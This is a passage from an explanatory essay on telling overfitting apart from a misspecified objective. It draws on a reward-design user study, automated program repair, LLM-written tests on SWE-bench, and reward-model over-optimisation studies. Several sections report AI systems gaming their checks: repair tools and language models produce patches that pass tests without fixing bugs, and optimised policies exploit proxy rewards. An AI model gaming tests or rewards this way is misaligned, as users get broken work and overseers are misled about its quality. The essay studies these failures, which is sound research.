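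Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and the algorithm's settings, and could train agents to test these choices. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Participants could have rewarded only the goal, giving 1 for every step on which the agent was not hungry and 0 for every other step. All the available algorithms could learn from that reward. But 97% of the participants added shaping rewards, such as points for not being thirsty.

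Booth and colleagues then calculated the best behaviour under each submitted reward and checked whether it achieved as much as the best behaviour under the true goal. They used value iteration, which works out the best policy from the rules of the world instead of learning it from a limited number of attempts, so an unlucky training run couldn't explain a failure. However, they used each participant's own discount factor, which controls how much later rewards count, and this may have contributed to some of the failures.

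There were 12 possible layouts of food and water. When the two were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) were valid. When they were as far apart as possible, only 14 (47%) were. The other 16 participants (53%) wrote rewards that failed to encode the task in at least one layout, though 11 of those 16 rewards worked in the easier layouts.

Two participants' rewards show what went wrong. Booth and colleagues identify the participants as P25 and P23.

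| The agent's state | True goal | P25's reward | P23's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

P25 ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a reward to match. The ranking looks fairly reasonable, except that it puts being hungry but not thirsty above being thirsty but not hungry, which is the reverse of the true goal. But a reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise its total reward, and under P25's rewards the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

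The arithmetic is clearest when food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance in the smaller of the study's two grids. An agent that keeps drinking earns 0.3 on nearly every step, with an occasional penalty when it gets thirsty. If it leaves for the food, its chance of arriving before it gets thirsty is only 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If it does arrive, it can eat for about ten steps on average before it gets thirsty, earning about a point per step. It then loses a point on each of the nine steps back to the water, which cancels most of what it earned by eating. Staying at the water therefore earns more reward, although an agent that never eats scores zero on the true goal.

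Most participants (83%) mentioned ranking states by how good they were, as P25 did. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time or how often the agent would visit each state. Booth and colleagues regard this short-sighted approach as the main cause of the invalid rewards.

P23 was one of the people who considered total reward, and said aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food. Despite recognizing this problem, P23 wrote a reward that gives 0.5 points for that state. This reward is valid when food and water are in adjacent corners, but not when they are far apart, where the best policy leaves the agent hungry.

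P23's reward also shows how a wrong objective can look like overfitting. Suppose an engineer trains and tests an agent in an easy layout, where it does well, and then moves it to a hard one, where it stays by the water. The engineer might say that the agent has overfitted to the easy layout and train it on all twelve layouts. This would reveal the problem but not fix it. The same reward is highest when the agent looks for food in the easy layouts and stays by the water in the hard ones, so a well-trained agent would learn to do that.

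### Overfitting a reward to an algorithm

Booth and colleagues also looked for a second fault, which they do call overfitting. A person who designs a reward by trial and error usually tests it with one learning algorithm and a few settings, and may end up with a reward that works well only with those. They define this by analogy with ordinary overfitting, with algorithms, settings and environments in place of training examples. Let *M*(*r*, *D*) be the average true performance of agents trained with reward *r* under the conditions *D*. A reward *r*₁ is overfitted to a limited set of conditions *D*₁ if there is another reward *r*₂ such that

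*M*(*r*₁, *D*₁) > *M*(*r*₂, *D*₁) and *M*(*r*₁, *D*) < *M*(*r*₂, *D*)

where *D* is the full range of conditions. Thompson's use of a single chip was a similar case.

Booth and colleagues tested how much the choice of algorithm and settings matters by training agents on 5,196 rewards and ranking the rewards by true performance. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). For example, one reward scored about 94,000 on average with a discount factor of 0.8 but under 13,000 with a factor of 0.99. When they compared four algorithms on 107 of the participants' rewards, the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.25.

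They could then test 22 of the participants for overfitting, those who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on all of these participants' rewards using standard versions of three algorithms. They counted a submission as overfitted if a reward the participant had rejected did much better than the submitted one with any of the three algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had overfitted. P20, for instance, rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

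The 68% figure is less reliable than the 53%. "Much better" meant a difference of at least 20,000 over 5,000 training episodes, which is only four more steps without hunger in each 200-step episode. Each score was an average of ten training runs, and these averages can vary by far more than 20,000. In the comparison of algorithms, one reward averaged 232,055 over ten runs and about 139,000 over the next 30. Booth and colleagues had picked that reward for its extreme result, so some decline was likely, but the size of the drop suggests that luck may account for some of the 15 cases. The test also left out the participants' own algorithms and settings, so even when a submitted reward did worse in the test, there was no evidence that it had done better in the conditions for which the participant chose it, as the formal definition requires.

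Booth and colleagues recommend that practitioners define two rewards, one to state the real problem and one that they can adjust to help a particular algorithm learn. A team that did this could change the second reward freely and still judge every agent by the first.

The study measured faults in the participants' rewards but did not ask them to diagnose a failure as overfitting or a wrong objective. Half of them mentioned a specific mistake at least once before changing their reward. P5, for example, noticed that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too high. But editing the reward was part of the task, so such remarks don't show whether participants would have suspected the reward in a larger project where someone else had written it. The 53% figure is good evidence that trained people often specify the wrong objective, even in a tiny world where they know the true goal, but it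 doesn't measure how often they would mistake the result for overfitting.

### Why people might confuse the two

People use "overfitting" for problems that need different fixes. How often this leads them to choose the wrong fix is unknown. Some possible causes of the confusion have more support than others.

Overfitting and a misspecified objective can produce the same symptoms. Ng gives three possible causes for a single warning sign. In Booth and colleagues' study, 11 invalid rewards worked in easy layouts and failed in harder ones, which is also how an overfitted agent would behave. This overlap probably leads to some wrong diagnoses, but neither Ng nor Booth and colleagues counted any.

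There is also good evidence that the meaning of "overfitting" has widened. Langford deliberately extended it to every way of overstating performance, and Recht's "contextual overfitting" includes distribution shift. TDWI's *Goodhart's Law and AI* (2026), an explainer for people who work with data, uses "benchmark overfitting" for deliberately optimising a model to do well on a benchmark. The association also runs from Goodhart's law to overfitting. The blog post *Goodhart's law* (2021), whose writer had recently come across the law, gives overfitting as the first application that came to mind. Still, a person can use the word loosely and repair a system correctly, as Langford's separate remedies show. *train test split* suggests describing the actual problem instead of "lazily" using the word.

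Another possible cause is that courses and contests usually supply the metric. A Kaggle competitor receives a dataset and a scoring rule. Questioning the rule won't improve the competitor's rank, but overfitting the public test set could ruin it. Published research often works similarly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks as the dominant method for evaluating machine learning models and coordinating research around shared problems. Someone who learns the subject this way will get much more practice at avoiding overfitting than at choosing a metric.

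This explanation is plausible but largely untested. Researchers could test it by comparing people who trained mainly on contests with people who had to define their own measures, but none of the work described here makes that comparison. Some teachers, including Ng, also warn about metrics directly. Thomas (2019) argues in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* that most current AI approaches optimise metrics and that doing so unthinkingly can cause serious harm. Domingos offers a related explanation for gaps in what students learn, saying that most textbooks are organised by type of model, which makes it easy to overlook the importance of how a model is evaluated.

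The last possible source of the confusion is the habit of testing on held-out data. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, says that machine learning "turns on one simple trick", which is to split the data into training and test sets. Domingos calls testing on the training data the most common mistake among beginners, so teachers have good reason to insist on the split. People may then assume that a better split or a larger test set would have caught any failure.

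The habit is real, but we can only guess how it affects diagnosis, and it could just as easily help as hurt. A good result on a large, untouched test set is evidence against overfitting in the narrow sense. An engineer who understands this should respond to a later failure by checking whether conditions have changed or the measure was wrong. The habit is harmful only if the engineer takes the good result as proof that the objective is right, or responds to the failure by collecting more test data with the same labels.

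## Does more test data help? Evidence from automated program repair

Automated program repair is a rare field where we can see what happens when people diagnose overfitting and act on it. A repair tool starts with a faulty program and a suite of tests, each pairing an input with an expected output. The bug makes the program fail at least one test, and the tool searches for a code change, called a *patch*, that makes the program pass them all. Passing the tests is only a proxy for working correctly, and tools often find patches that pass every test without properly fixing the bug.

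In 2015, researchers named this problem overfitting, and the field then tried the usual remedy, more test data. Researchers can measure the results fairly well because the standard collections of bugs include human-written fixes. They can compare a tool's patch with the human one, or change only the tests and keep everything else the same.

### Patches that deleted the problem

An early tool, GenProg, uses an evolutionary algorithm. It makes random patches by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the program, and its fitness function is based on the tests that each patch passes. GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in C programs. When Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked the patches, they found correct ones for only 2 of the 105. (The task was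 partly unfair, since 36 of the "defects" were features that the developers had deliberately changed.)

For 37 of the 55 supposedly repaired defects, no patch gave the right outputs even on the original tests. Some of the test scripts ignored the program's output and checked only whether it ended with exit code 0, which normally means it finished without an error. More test inputs would not have helped unless the scripts also checked the outputs, so this was a simple case of objective misspecification.

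Most of the patches that gave the right outputs worked by removing code. Of GenProg's 110 such patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. Across the three tools Qi and colleagues studied, such patches removed features users wanted and opened new security holes. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correctly repaired 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

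Deletions can pass when the tests barely cover the deleted features, so better tests ought to help. But when Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again on those defects, it found no patches.

They suggest two possible reasons. GenProg may be unable to express the right patch, since it can only delete and copy existing code. Another tool could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have produced only 3 of those. The search may also have too little guidance. Most defects came with a single failing test, so a nearly correct patch scores no better than the original program. Extra tests can therefore stop a tool from accepting a bad patch without helping it find a good one.

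Java tools had a similar problem. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) reports that the tools produced patches for 47 of 224 bugs but correctly repaired only 9. It attributes this to "under-specified bugs", whose tests allow trivial or incorrect patches to pass. This sounds more like a misspecified objective than overfitting, although both descriptions fit a test suite that covers too little.

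### One suite for repair and another for assessment

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues introduced the comparison with machine learning. They called the tests a tool uses during repair "training" data and kept a second suite as "held-out" data. A patch had overfitted if it passed the training tests but failed held-out ones.

The researchers collected 998 faulty programs that students had submitted for six assignments in an introductory C course. Each assignment had two test suites, one of which the instructor had written from the assignment's requirements. The researchers produced the other mainly by running KLEE, a tool that generates inputs to exercise every branch of a program, on the instructor's solution. Both suites had reliable expected answers, so they differed mainly in which inputs they covered.

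Smith and colleagues had GenProg and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, repair programs using the instructor's tests, then assessed the patches with the generated suite. For each tool, the median patch passed all its training tests but only 75% of the held-out tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break working behaviour than to fix anything.

More test data helped. When the tools received a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructor's tests, the patches based on larger suites passed more held-out tests. The trend was statistically clear, though a linear fit explained little of the variation.

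One of their examples shows why extra tests can help. A student's program was supposed to return the median of three numbers. GenProg repaired it using the six generated tests, and one of its patches added a rule that if the second number is smaller than the first, the program should normally return the third. Only one of the six tests, (2, 0, 1), had a second number smaller than the first, and its median happens to be the third number. On the instructor's input (6, 2, 8), the patched program returns 8 instead of 6. All six expected answers were right, but the tests covered too few cases. Adding the instructor's test would have ruled out this patch.

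The source of the tests mattered more than their number. Patches based on the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches based on the instructor's tests did on the generated ones. A larger suite may therefore be less useful than a smaller one that a person designed around the requirements.

Two other standard remedies for overfitting did little. GenProg can trim each patch to its essential changes, much as regularisation favours simpler models, but trimmed patches did no better on held-out tests. Combining several patches by majority vote helped slightly in one case, when TrpAutoRepair had used the weaker generated suite. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and their results did not differ significantly from the tools'.

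The programs were very short, and the instructor's solution could be run to get the correct output for any input. Developers with a new bug in a large program don't have a correct version to run.

### Generating tests for real bugs

Writing tests by hand is slow, so an obvious next step is to generate them automatically. Generating inputs is fairly easy, but each test also needs an *oracle*, a way to determine the correct output for its input. Without a correct version of the program, a test generator usually runs the current version and records what it returns as the expected output. This works well for detecting accidental changes to a working program, but if the program has a bug, some of the recorded outputs will be wrong. This is a form of the *oracle problem*, the difficulty of determining what a program should output.

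In *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018) studied how this affects repair, using 224 bugs from four open-source Java projects. Their repair tool, Nopol, fixes faulty conditions and adds missing ones. It turns the tests into logical constraints and uses a solver to find a condition that satisfies them all.

Yu and colleagues divide overfitting into two faults. A patch can break behaviour that was correct, which they call *regression introduction*. It can also fix the program for only some of the inputs the bug affects, which they call *incomplete fixing*. A patch can have both faults.

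Their method works as follows:

1. Nopol looks for a patch using only the developers' tests.
2. A generator called EvoSuite creates tests for the files that the patch changes. It takes the expected outputs from the unpatched, faulty program.
3. The method adds one generated test and runs Nopol again, allowing twice the time that the original patch took.
4. If Nopol finds a patch, the method keeps the test and the new patch. Otherwise it discards the test. It then tries the next one.

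The last step is meant to remove tests with wrong answers. If a generated test requires the buggy behaviour and the developers' tests require the correct behaviour, Nopol should not be able to satisfy both.

Nopol found an initial patch for 42 of the 224 bugs. Tests exposed broken behaviour in 19 of these patches and incomplete fixes in 13; 6 patches had both faults. Yu and colleagues then added the generated tests. For most bugs, they repeated the process 30 times with different random tests.

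The extra tests reduced broken behaviour for 16 of the 19 bugs, eliminating all detected cases for six of them, and made it worse for two. They had much less effect on incomplete fixes, which improved for two bugs, got worse for two, and stayed the same for nine.

The good result has limits because Yu and colleagues measured it with tests from the same generator. Those tests had found no fault in 16 of the original patches, but a manual check showed that 14 of the 16 were wrong. The researchers also checked one new patch for each bug whose patch had changed. Only one bug went from a wrong patch to a correct one, which brought the total to 3 correct patches out of 42. The generated tests often made patches less harmful but rarely led to a complete repair.

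Filtering out wrong answers also failed where it was most needed. EvoSuite generated tests with wrong answers for 17 bugs. For four, the method discarded every such test, but the original patch already handled the affected inputs correctly. For the other 13, it discarded only some or none. A wrong answer contradicts the developers' tests only if those tests already determine the right behaviour, which they usually don't when a fix is incomplete.

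Yu and colleagues' method for detecting incomplete fixes gives further evidence that the expected answers were the main problem. They replaced the wrong answers in the generated tests with the outputs of the developers' corrected program, and the same inputs then exposed the incomplete fixes in all 13 patches. But they did not rerun Nopol with the corrected answers, so it is unclear how many of the 13 bugs it could have repaired.

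### A small example

Suppose a museum admits children under 12 for free and charges everyone else £10. Its ticket program mistakenly uses the condition "age < 9", so it charges children aged 9, 10 and 11.

The developers have three tests: a 5-year-old gets in free, a 30-year-old pays £10, and a 10-year-old gets in free. They added the last test after a parent complained, and it is the only one the program fails. A repair tool can change the age limit in the condition. The correct limit is 12, but any whole number from 11 to 30 makes the program pass all three tests.

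Suppose the tool chooses 20. This fixes the bug for all three affected ages, but teenagers now also get in free. A test generator runs the original program for a 15-year-old and records £10, which is correct. This new test rules out a limit of 20, and a similar test for a 12-year-old rules out every limit above 12. The extra tests prevent the patch from breaking something that used to work.

Now suppose the tool chooses 11, which still charges 11-year-olds. The same generator produces the following tests.

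| Age | Recorded answer | Correct answer | What happens to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | £10 | Free | The tool discards it, because no age limit can charge a 9-year-old and admit a 10-year-old for free |
| 11 | £10 | Free | The tool keeps it, because a limit of 11 satisfies it |
| 12 | £10 | £10 | The tool keeps it, because a limit of 11 satisfies it |

If the generator tests every age from 0 to 100, the only limit that satisfies all the remaining tests is 11. The tool might have chosen the correct limit by luck when it had three tests, but now it is certain to choose the wrong one. The sampling gap is closed, and the remaining gap is entirely a proxy gap. Correcting the recorded answer for 11-year-olds would leave 12 as the only possible limit.

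### Language models that write their own tests

Language models can now repair bugs from a written description. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives a model the code of a Python project and a description of a real problem in it. The model writes a patch, and the benchmark runs hidden tests from the developers' fix. New problems rarely come with a test, so many repair systems have a language model write one from the description. Such a test need not copy the faulty program's behaviour, but the model may misunderstand the description and make the same mistake in the patch and the test.

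*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) measured how often patches overfit on 449 tasks, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A patch counted as overfitted if it passed the generated test but failed either the hidden tests for the problem or the relevant existing tests. If the first patch failed the generated test, the model could revise the patch or the test for up to 15 rounds.

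| Model | Stage | Patches that passed the generated test | Of these, overfitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before refinement | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After refinement | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | Before refinement | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After refinement | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

With Claude, refinement produced 22 more patches that passed the generated test, but 14 of them were overfitted. Refinement mostly turned visibly wrong patches into wrong patches that passed the test. Only two tasks went from solved to unsolved, and the net gain was five solved tasks.

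Ahmed and colleagues also tried hiding the generated test from the model during refinement. In the strictest version, the model was told only whether its patch had passed. With Claude, this reduced overfitted patches from 14 to 8, but also reduced correct ones from 8 to 6. The overfitting rate fell from 64% to 57%, which could easily be due to chance with so few patches. With GPT-4o, the rate rose from 59% to 69%. Hiding a test can make it harder to exploit, but it doesn't correct a wrong answer in the test or add missing cases.

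In one of their examples, the generated test was correct but too narrow. A web framework displayed data in Python's format when it should have used the similar JSON format. The test checked only one ordinary value. After refinement, the patch displayed that value correctly but showed a blank placeholder for any value that couldn't be converted to JSON. The hidden tests included such a value and expected the framework to display it in its original form. Another generated test could have caught this mistake if it had covered such a value and expected the right output.

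Other failures may have come from wrong tests. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the patch, the test or both could be at fault, and that finding out which would require a large manual study. More tests of the same kind would therefore fix only some of the 21.8%.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave the models each problem's hidden tests during refinement. Among patches that passed these tests, only 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's failed the existing tests. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because a patch now had fewer unseen tests to fail. But they suggest that a patch can pass a reliable test of the new behaviour and still break something else.

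### Stronger tests and newer models

The hidden tests are also a proxy. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how researchers decide whether a patch is correct. One of them, PatchDiff, examined 877 patches that had passed the SWE-bench tests. When the researchers ran all the developers' available tests, 68 of the patches failed. They also flagged 260 patches as suspicious after generating inputs on which those patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes. They inspected 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and found that 22 were wrong and 4 were correct. They remained uncertain about the other 51 because, even knowing the developers' solution, they could not determine what the program was supposed to do.

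Tests can also be too strict. Another project, SWE-ABS, strengthened the tests for a 500-task version of SWE-bench. Before the main experiment, its researchers found that their new tests for 53 tasks depended on details of the developers' patch, so a different but valid solution could have failed. After they revised or removed those tests, the stronger suite rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, though some of the rejected patches may still have been valid.

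Wu and colleagues distinguish between adding tests after a repair tool has finished and adding them while it is still searching. After the tool has finished, additional tests can only reduce the number of patches that pass. If the tool searches with the added tests, they can guide it to a better patch, but running them leaves less time to try others. In one study of small programs, larger test suites reduced some overfitting but could also reduce the number of correct repairs found within the time limit.

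The models that Ahmed and colleagues tested are now old. Newer ones may overfit less often, but the evidence is mixed. In *SpecBench*, stronger models did better on hidden tests without closing the gap between hidden and visible results, and *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reports that this gap grows with the size of the code.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, assembled 112 real security bugs from 84 projects and added tests that the original developers had written. Newer models passed only slightly more of these tests than older ones. Le and colleagues conclude that models are getting better at suppressing a bug's symptoms but not at producing patches that satisfy the developers' tests. Suppressing symptoms resembles the way GenProg deleted code. However, the developers' tests also check whether a patch follows the project's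 design, so a patch could fail them and still remove the bug.

Current coding agents also struggle to write tests that separate good patches from bad ones. *SWEPatchTest* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines this on 619 tasks with more than 82,000 candidate patches. The best of the main systems wrote tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fix for 59% of tasks. Its tests also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every incorrect one for only 9% of tasks. This stricter standard is demanding, and "correct" means only that a patch passed the benchmark's official tests. Training models on carefully selected examples of test writing roughly tripled their success rate on it.

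### When more tests help

More tests help when their expected outputs are right and the existing tests cover too little. In one study that Wu and colleagues review, researchers generated random inputs and took the expected outputs from the developers' fixed programs. The resulting tests exposed 274 of 381 patches that earlier work had labelled as overfitted. They also flagged 16 of the 257 patches labelled as correct. Ten of those labels were wrong, and the other six flags were false alarms.

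Tests catch fewer faults when their expected results come from the faulty program. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models wrote tests based on faulty code. The tests inherited the code's faults, and their fault detection rate fell from 25% to about 14%.

Language models also make mistakes when they write tests from a description. *Nexus* (2025) examined the incorrect tests that a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, wrote for seven benchmarks. On every benchmark, about 80% or more of the errors were wrong expected outputs, and the rest were invalid inputs. Asking such a model for more tests will cover more inputs, but many of the expected outputs may still be wrong.

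The field's terms do little to distinguish these cases. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) defines an overfitting patch as one that passes all the available tests but is wrong "due to limitations of the validation oracle". This definition covers both suites with too few tests and suites with bad ones. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) applies the word to tests as well. It calls a test an "overfitting testcase" if it fails on both the faulty program and the developers' fix but passes on the model's patch. Such a test needs to be corrected or removed.

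A few kinds of oracle don't require a correct version of the program. A test can check that the program doesn't crash or misuse memory, since developers almost never want either. Wu and colleagues report that a tool called Opad used these checks to reject 321 of 427 overfitted patches. But when its developers built it into a repair tool, it led to only one additional correct repair. Crash checks also can't detect a program that, like the museum's, runs smoothly but returns the wrong answer.

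Written requirements can supply answers for those cases. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) turned ten real Java bugs into plain-language requirements and asked five language models to write code that determines the correct outputs. The models saw neither the program nor any example outputs. Their answers agreed with the requirements more closely than with the program under test. Ten bugs is a small sample, and the researchers wrote the requirements after seeing the developers' fixes, which isn't possible for a new bug. But many programs have some independent statement of what they should do. The museum's developers, for example, could take the expected answers from its price list.

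## Do regularisation and ensembles help? Evidence from learned reward models

Besides collecting more data, engineers treat overfitting with regularisation, which limits how hard they fit or optimise a model, and with ensembles, which combine several models so that their individual mistakes partly cancel. Researchers have tested both on reward models, the learned scores that developers use to train chatbots. A reward model can be wrong because it learned too little from its human raters or because it learned the raters' own mistakes, so it is a good test of which faults these remedies fix.

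### How a reward model works

Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a model to give each answer a score, *r*, so that the predicted chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance is 73%. With a two-point lead it is 88%.

Developers commonly optimise against the finished reward model in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model itself. Researchers use the *KL divergence* to measure how far either method has moved from the starting model. This is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n it is about log *n* − (*n*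 − 1)/*n*, so the best of 1,000 answers gives 5.9 and the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

A reward model's scores can be wrong because the developers collected too few comparisons, which Lambert calls estimation error. The model may also be too small to represent the raters' preferences, however many comparisons it is trained on, which is model mismatch. Or the model may predict the raters' judgements perfectly, but the objective is misspecified because those judgements differ from what users need, for example when a hurried rater picks a confident answer without checking its facts. Of these causes, only the shortage of comparisons is overfitting in the narrow sense.

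Optimisation makes all of these errors matter more because it searches for unusual answers with very high scores, while the comparisons mostly cover ordinary ones. A reward model can therefore do well on held-out comparisons but badly on the answers the search finds.

### The gold-model experiment

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any simplified reward could mislead, but they did not show how soon one would. Measuring this would require fresh human ratings at every stage of training, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy. As optimisation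 continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, and let *R* be the gain in the gold score over the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted their results:

best-of-n sampling: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and would fall to zero if *d* reached 5. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

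Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they used it to predict results for up to 60,000. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

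In the gold-model experiment, the gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the proxies can fail only by learning that standard imperfectly. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when developers optimise the wrong objective, though people often cite it as evidence of that. Gao and colleagues call the error-free labels the main limitation of their work, because real raters may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. They mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model that reproduced the raters' error would have given the hand the highest score.

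### More comparisons and larger reward models

More labels helped, as expected given that the labels were correct. The proxies were hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, but beyond that, more data raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, whereas training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

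Larger reward models also did better. In reinforcement learning, α stayed roughly constant as the reward model grew, while β fell smoothly. In the invented best-of-n example, halving β would double both the distance to the peak and the gain there, so developers could optimise much further before the gold score began to fall. Enlarging the language model being trained from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed where the gold score peaked. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, however, and in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, larger agents found worse exploits.

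The returns from more comparisons diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and newer proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with each proxy grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under that rule alone, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the attainable gain by only about 40%, though the fitted curves also include a constant, so the observed ratio can differ. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in direct proportion to the number of comparisons fitted much worse.

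Aouad and colleagues also derive a rule for how far to optimise, which is that the KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Stopping sooner wastes information, and going further risks fitting the proxy's mistakes. The rule is useful for a team with good raters and a limited budget. But if the raters are misleading, a team could follow it exactly and still train a chatbot that fails its users while pleasing the raters.

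### Penalties for moving too far

Developers usually build this restraint into reinforcement learning by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made the gold score settle earlier but did not improve it at any given distance from the starting model. The effect was much like stopping early, though they caution that this result may depend on their training settings. A penalty that acts like early stopping only delays the decline, and developers still have to find out where the decline begins.

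Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that the usual penalty measures the wrong kind of departure from the starting policy. It compares the actions that the old and new policies choose in each situation, but small differences in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks similar to the starting policy, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore compares how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there.

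They also replace the KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*, which averages how many times more common each outcome has become, minus one, rather than the logarithm of that number. An outcome that has become 1,000 times more common counts as about 7 in the KL average and 999 in the chi-squared, so the new penalty is much larger for behaviour that the starting policy almost never showed.

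Their theorem shows when this is safe. Let *r* now stand for the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the starting policy, and measure gains in standard deviations under that policy. Provided the new policy does nothing that the old one never did,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × chi-squared divergence)) / *r*

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1.5. With a divergence of 4, the true gain is at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or about 0.4. With a divergence of 9, the numerator is negative, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement.

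Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in several environments, including three adapted from Pan and colleagues. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
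| Proxy, usual KL penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tested |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy was disastrous in every column. The chi-squared penalty prevented this and beat the starting policy each time. It achieved about 85% of the improvement available from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. The pandemic proxy left out the political downsides of some decisions, and staying close to the starting policy does not correct that omission.

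These are also best-case results. For each penalty, the table shows results at the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a real team couldn't measure so freely. The strength recommended in the theory depends on the correlation between proxy and true reward, but estimating that correlation also requires some true rewards. In the chatbot test, the "true" reward was a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it directly because they found it could be hacked too.

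### Two reward models from the same raters

A team without a gold model can still look for overfitting by training a second reward model on different comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment of this kind, which Lambert uses to illustrate over-optimisation. Two reward models were each trained on half of the human comparisons, and their scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust.

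The same design hides any fault that the halves share. For a given answer, let *u* be its value to users, *b* the raters' shared bias, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ the errors that each reward model makes in learning from its own half. The two scores are then

*r*₁ = *u* + *b* + *e*₁ and *r*₂ = *u* + *b* + *e*₂

Subtracting one model's score from the other's leaves *e*₁ − *e*₂. The bias cancels, so the two models can agree perfectly however large the bias is. Any error they have in common also cancels, and they can have some in common because both start from similar pretrained networks. Bai and colleagues warn that their two models may share failures.

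They also give reasons to suspect a bias. Their own researchers agreed with the paid raters on only about 63% of comparisons. This doesn't show who was right, but the raters often preferred answers containing links that didn't work. Such preferences would appear in both halves of the data, so someone would have to click the links to discover the problem.

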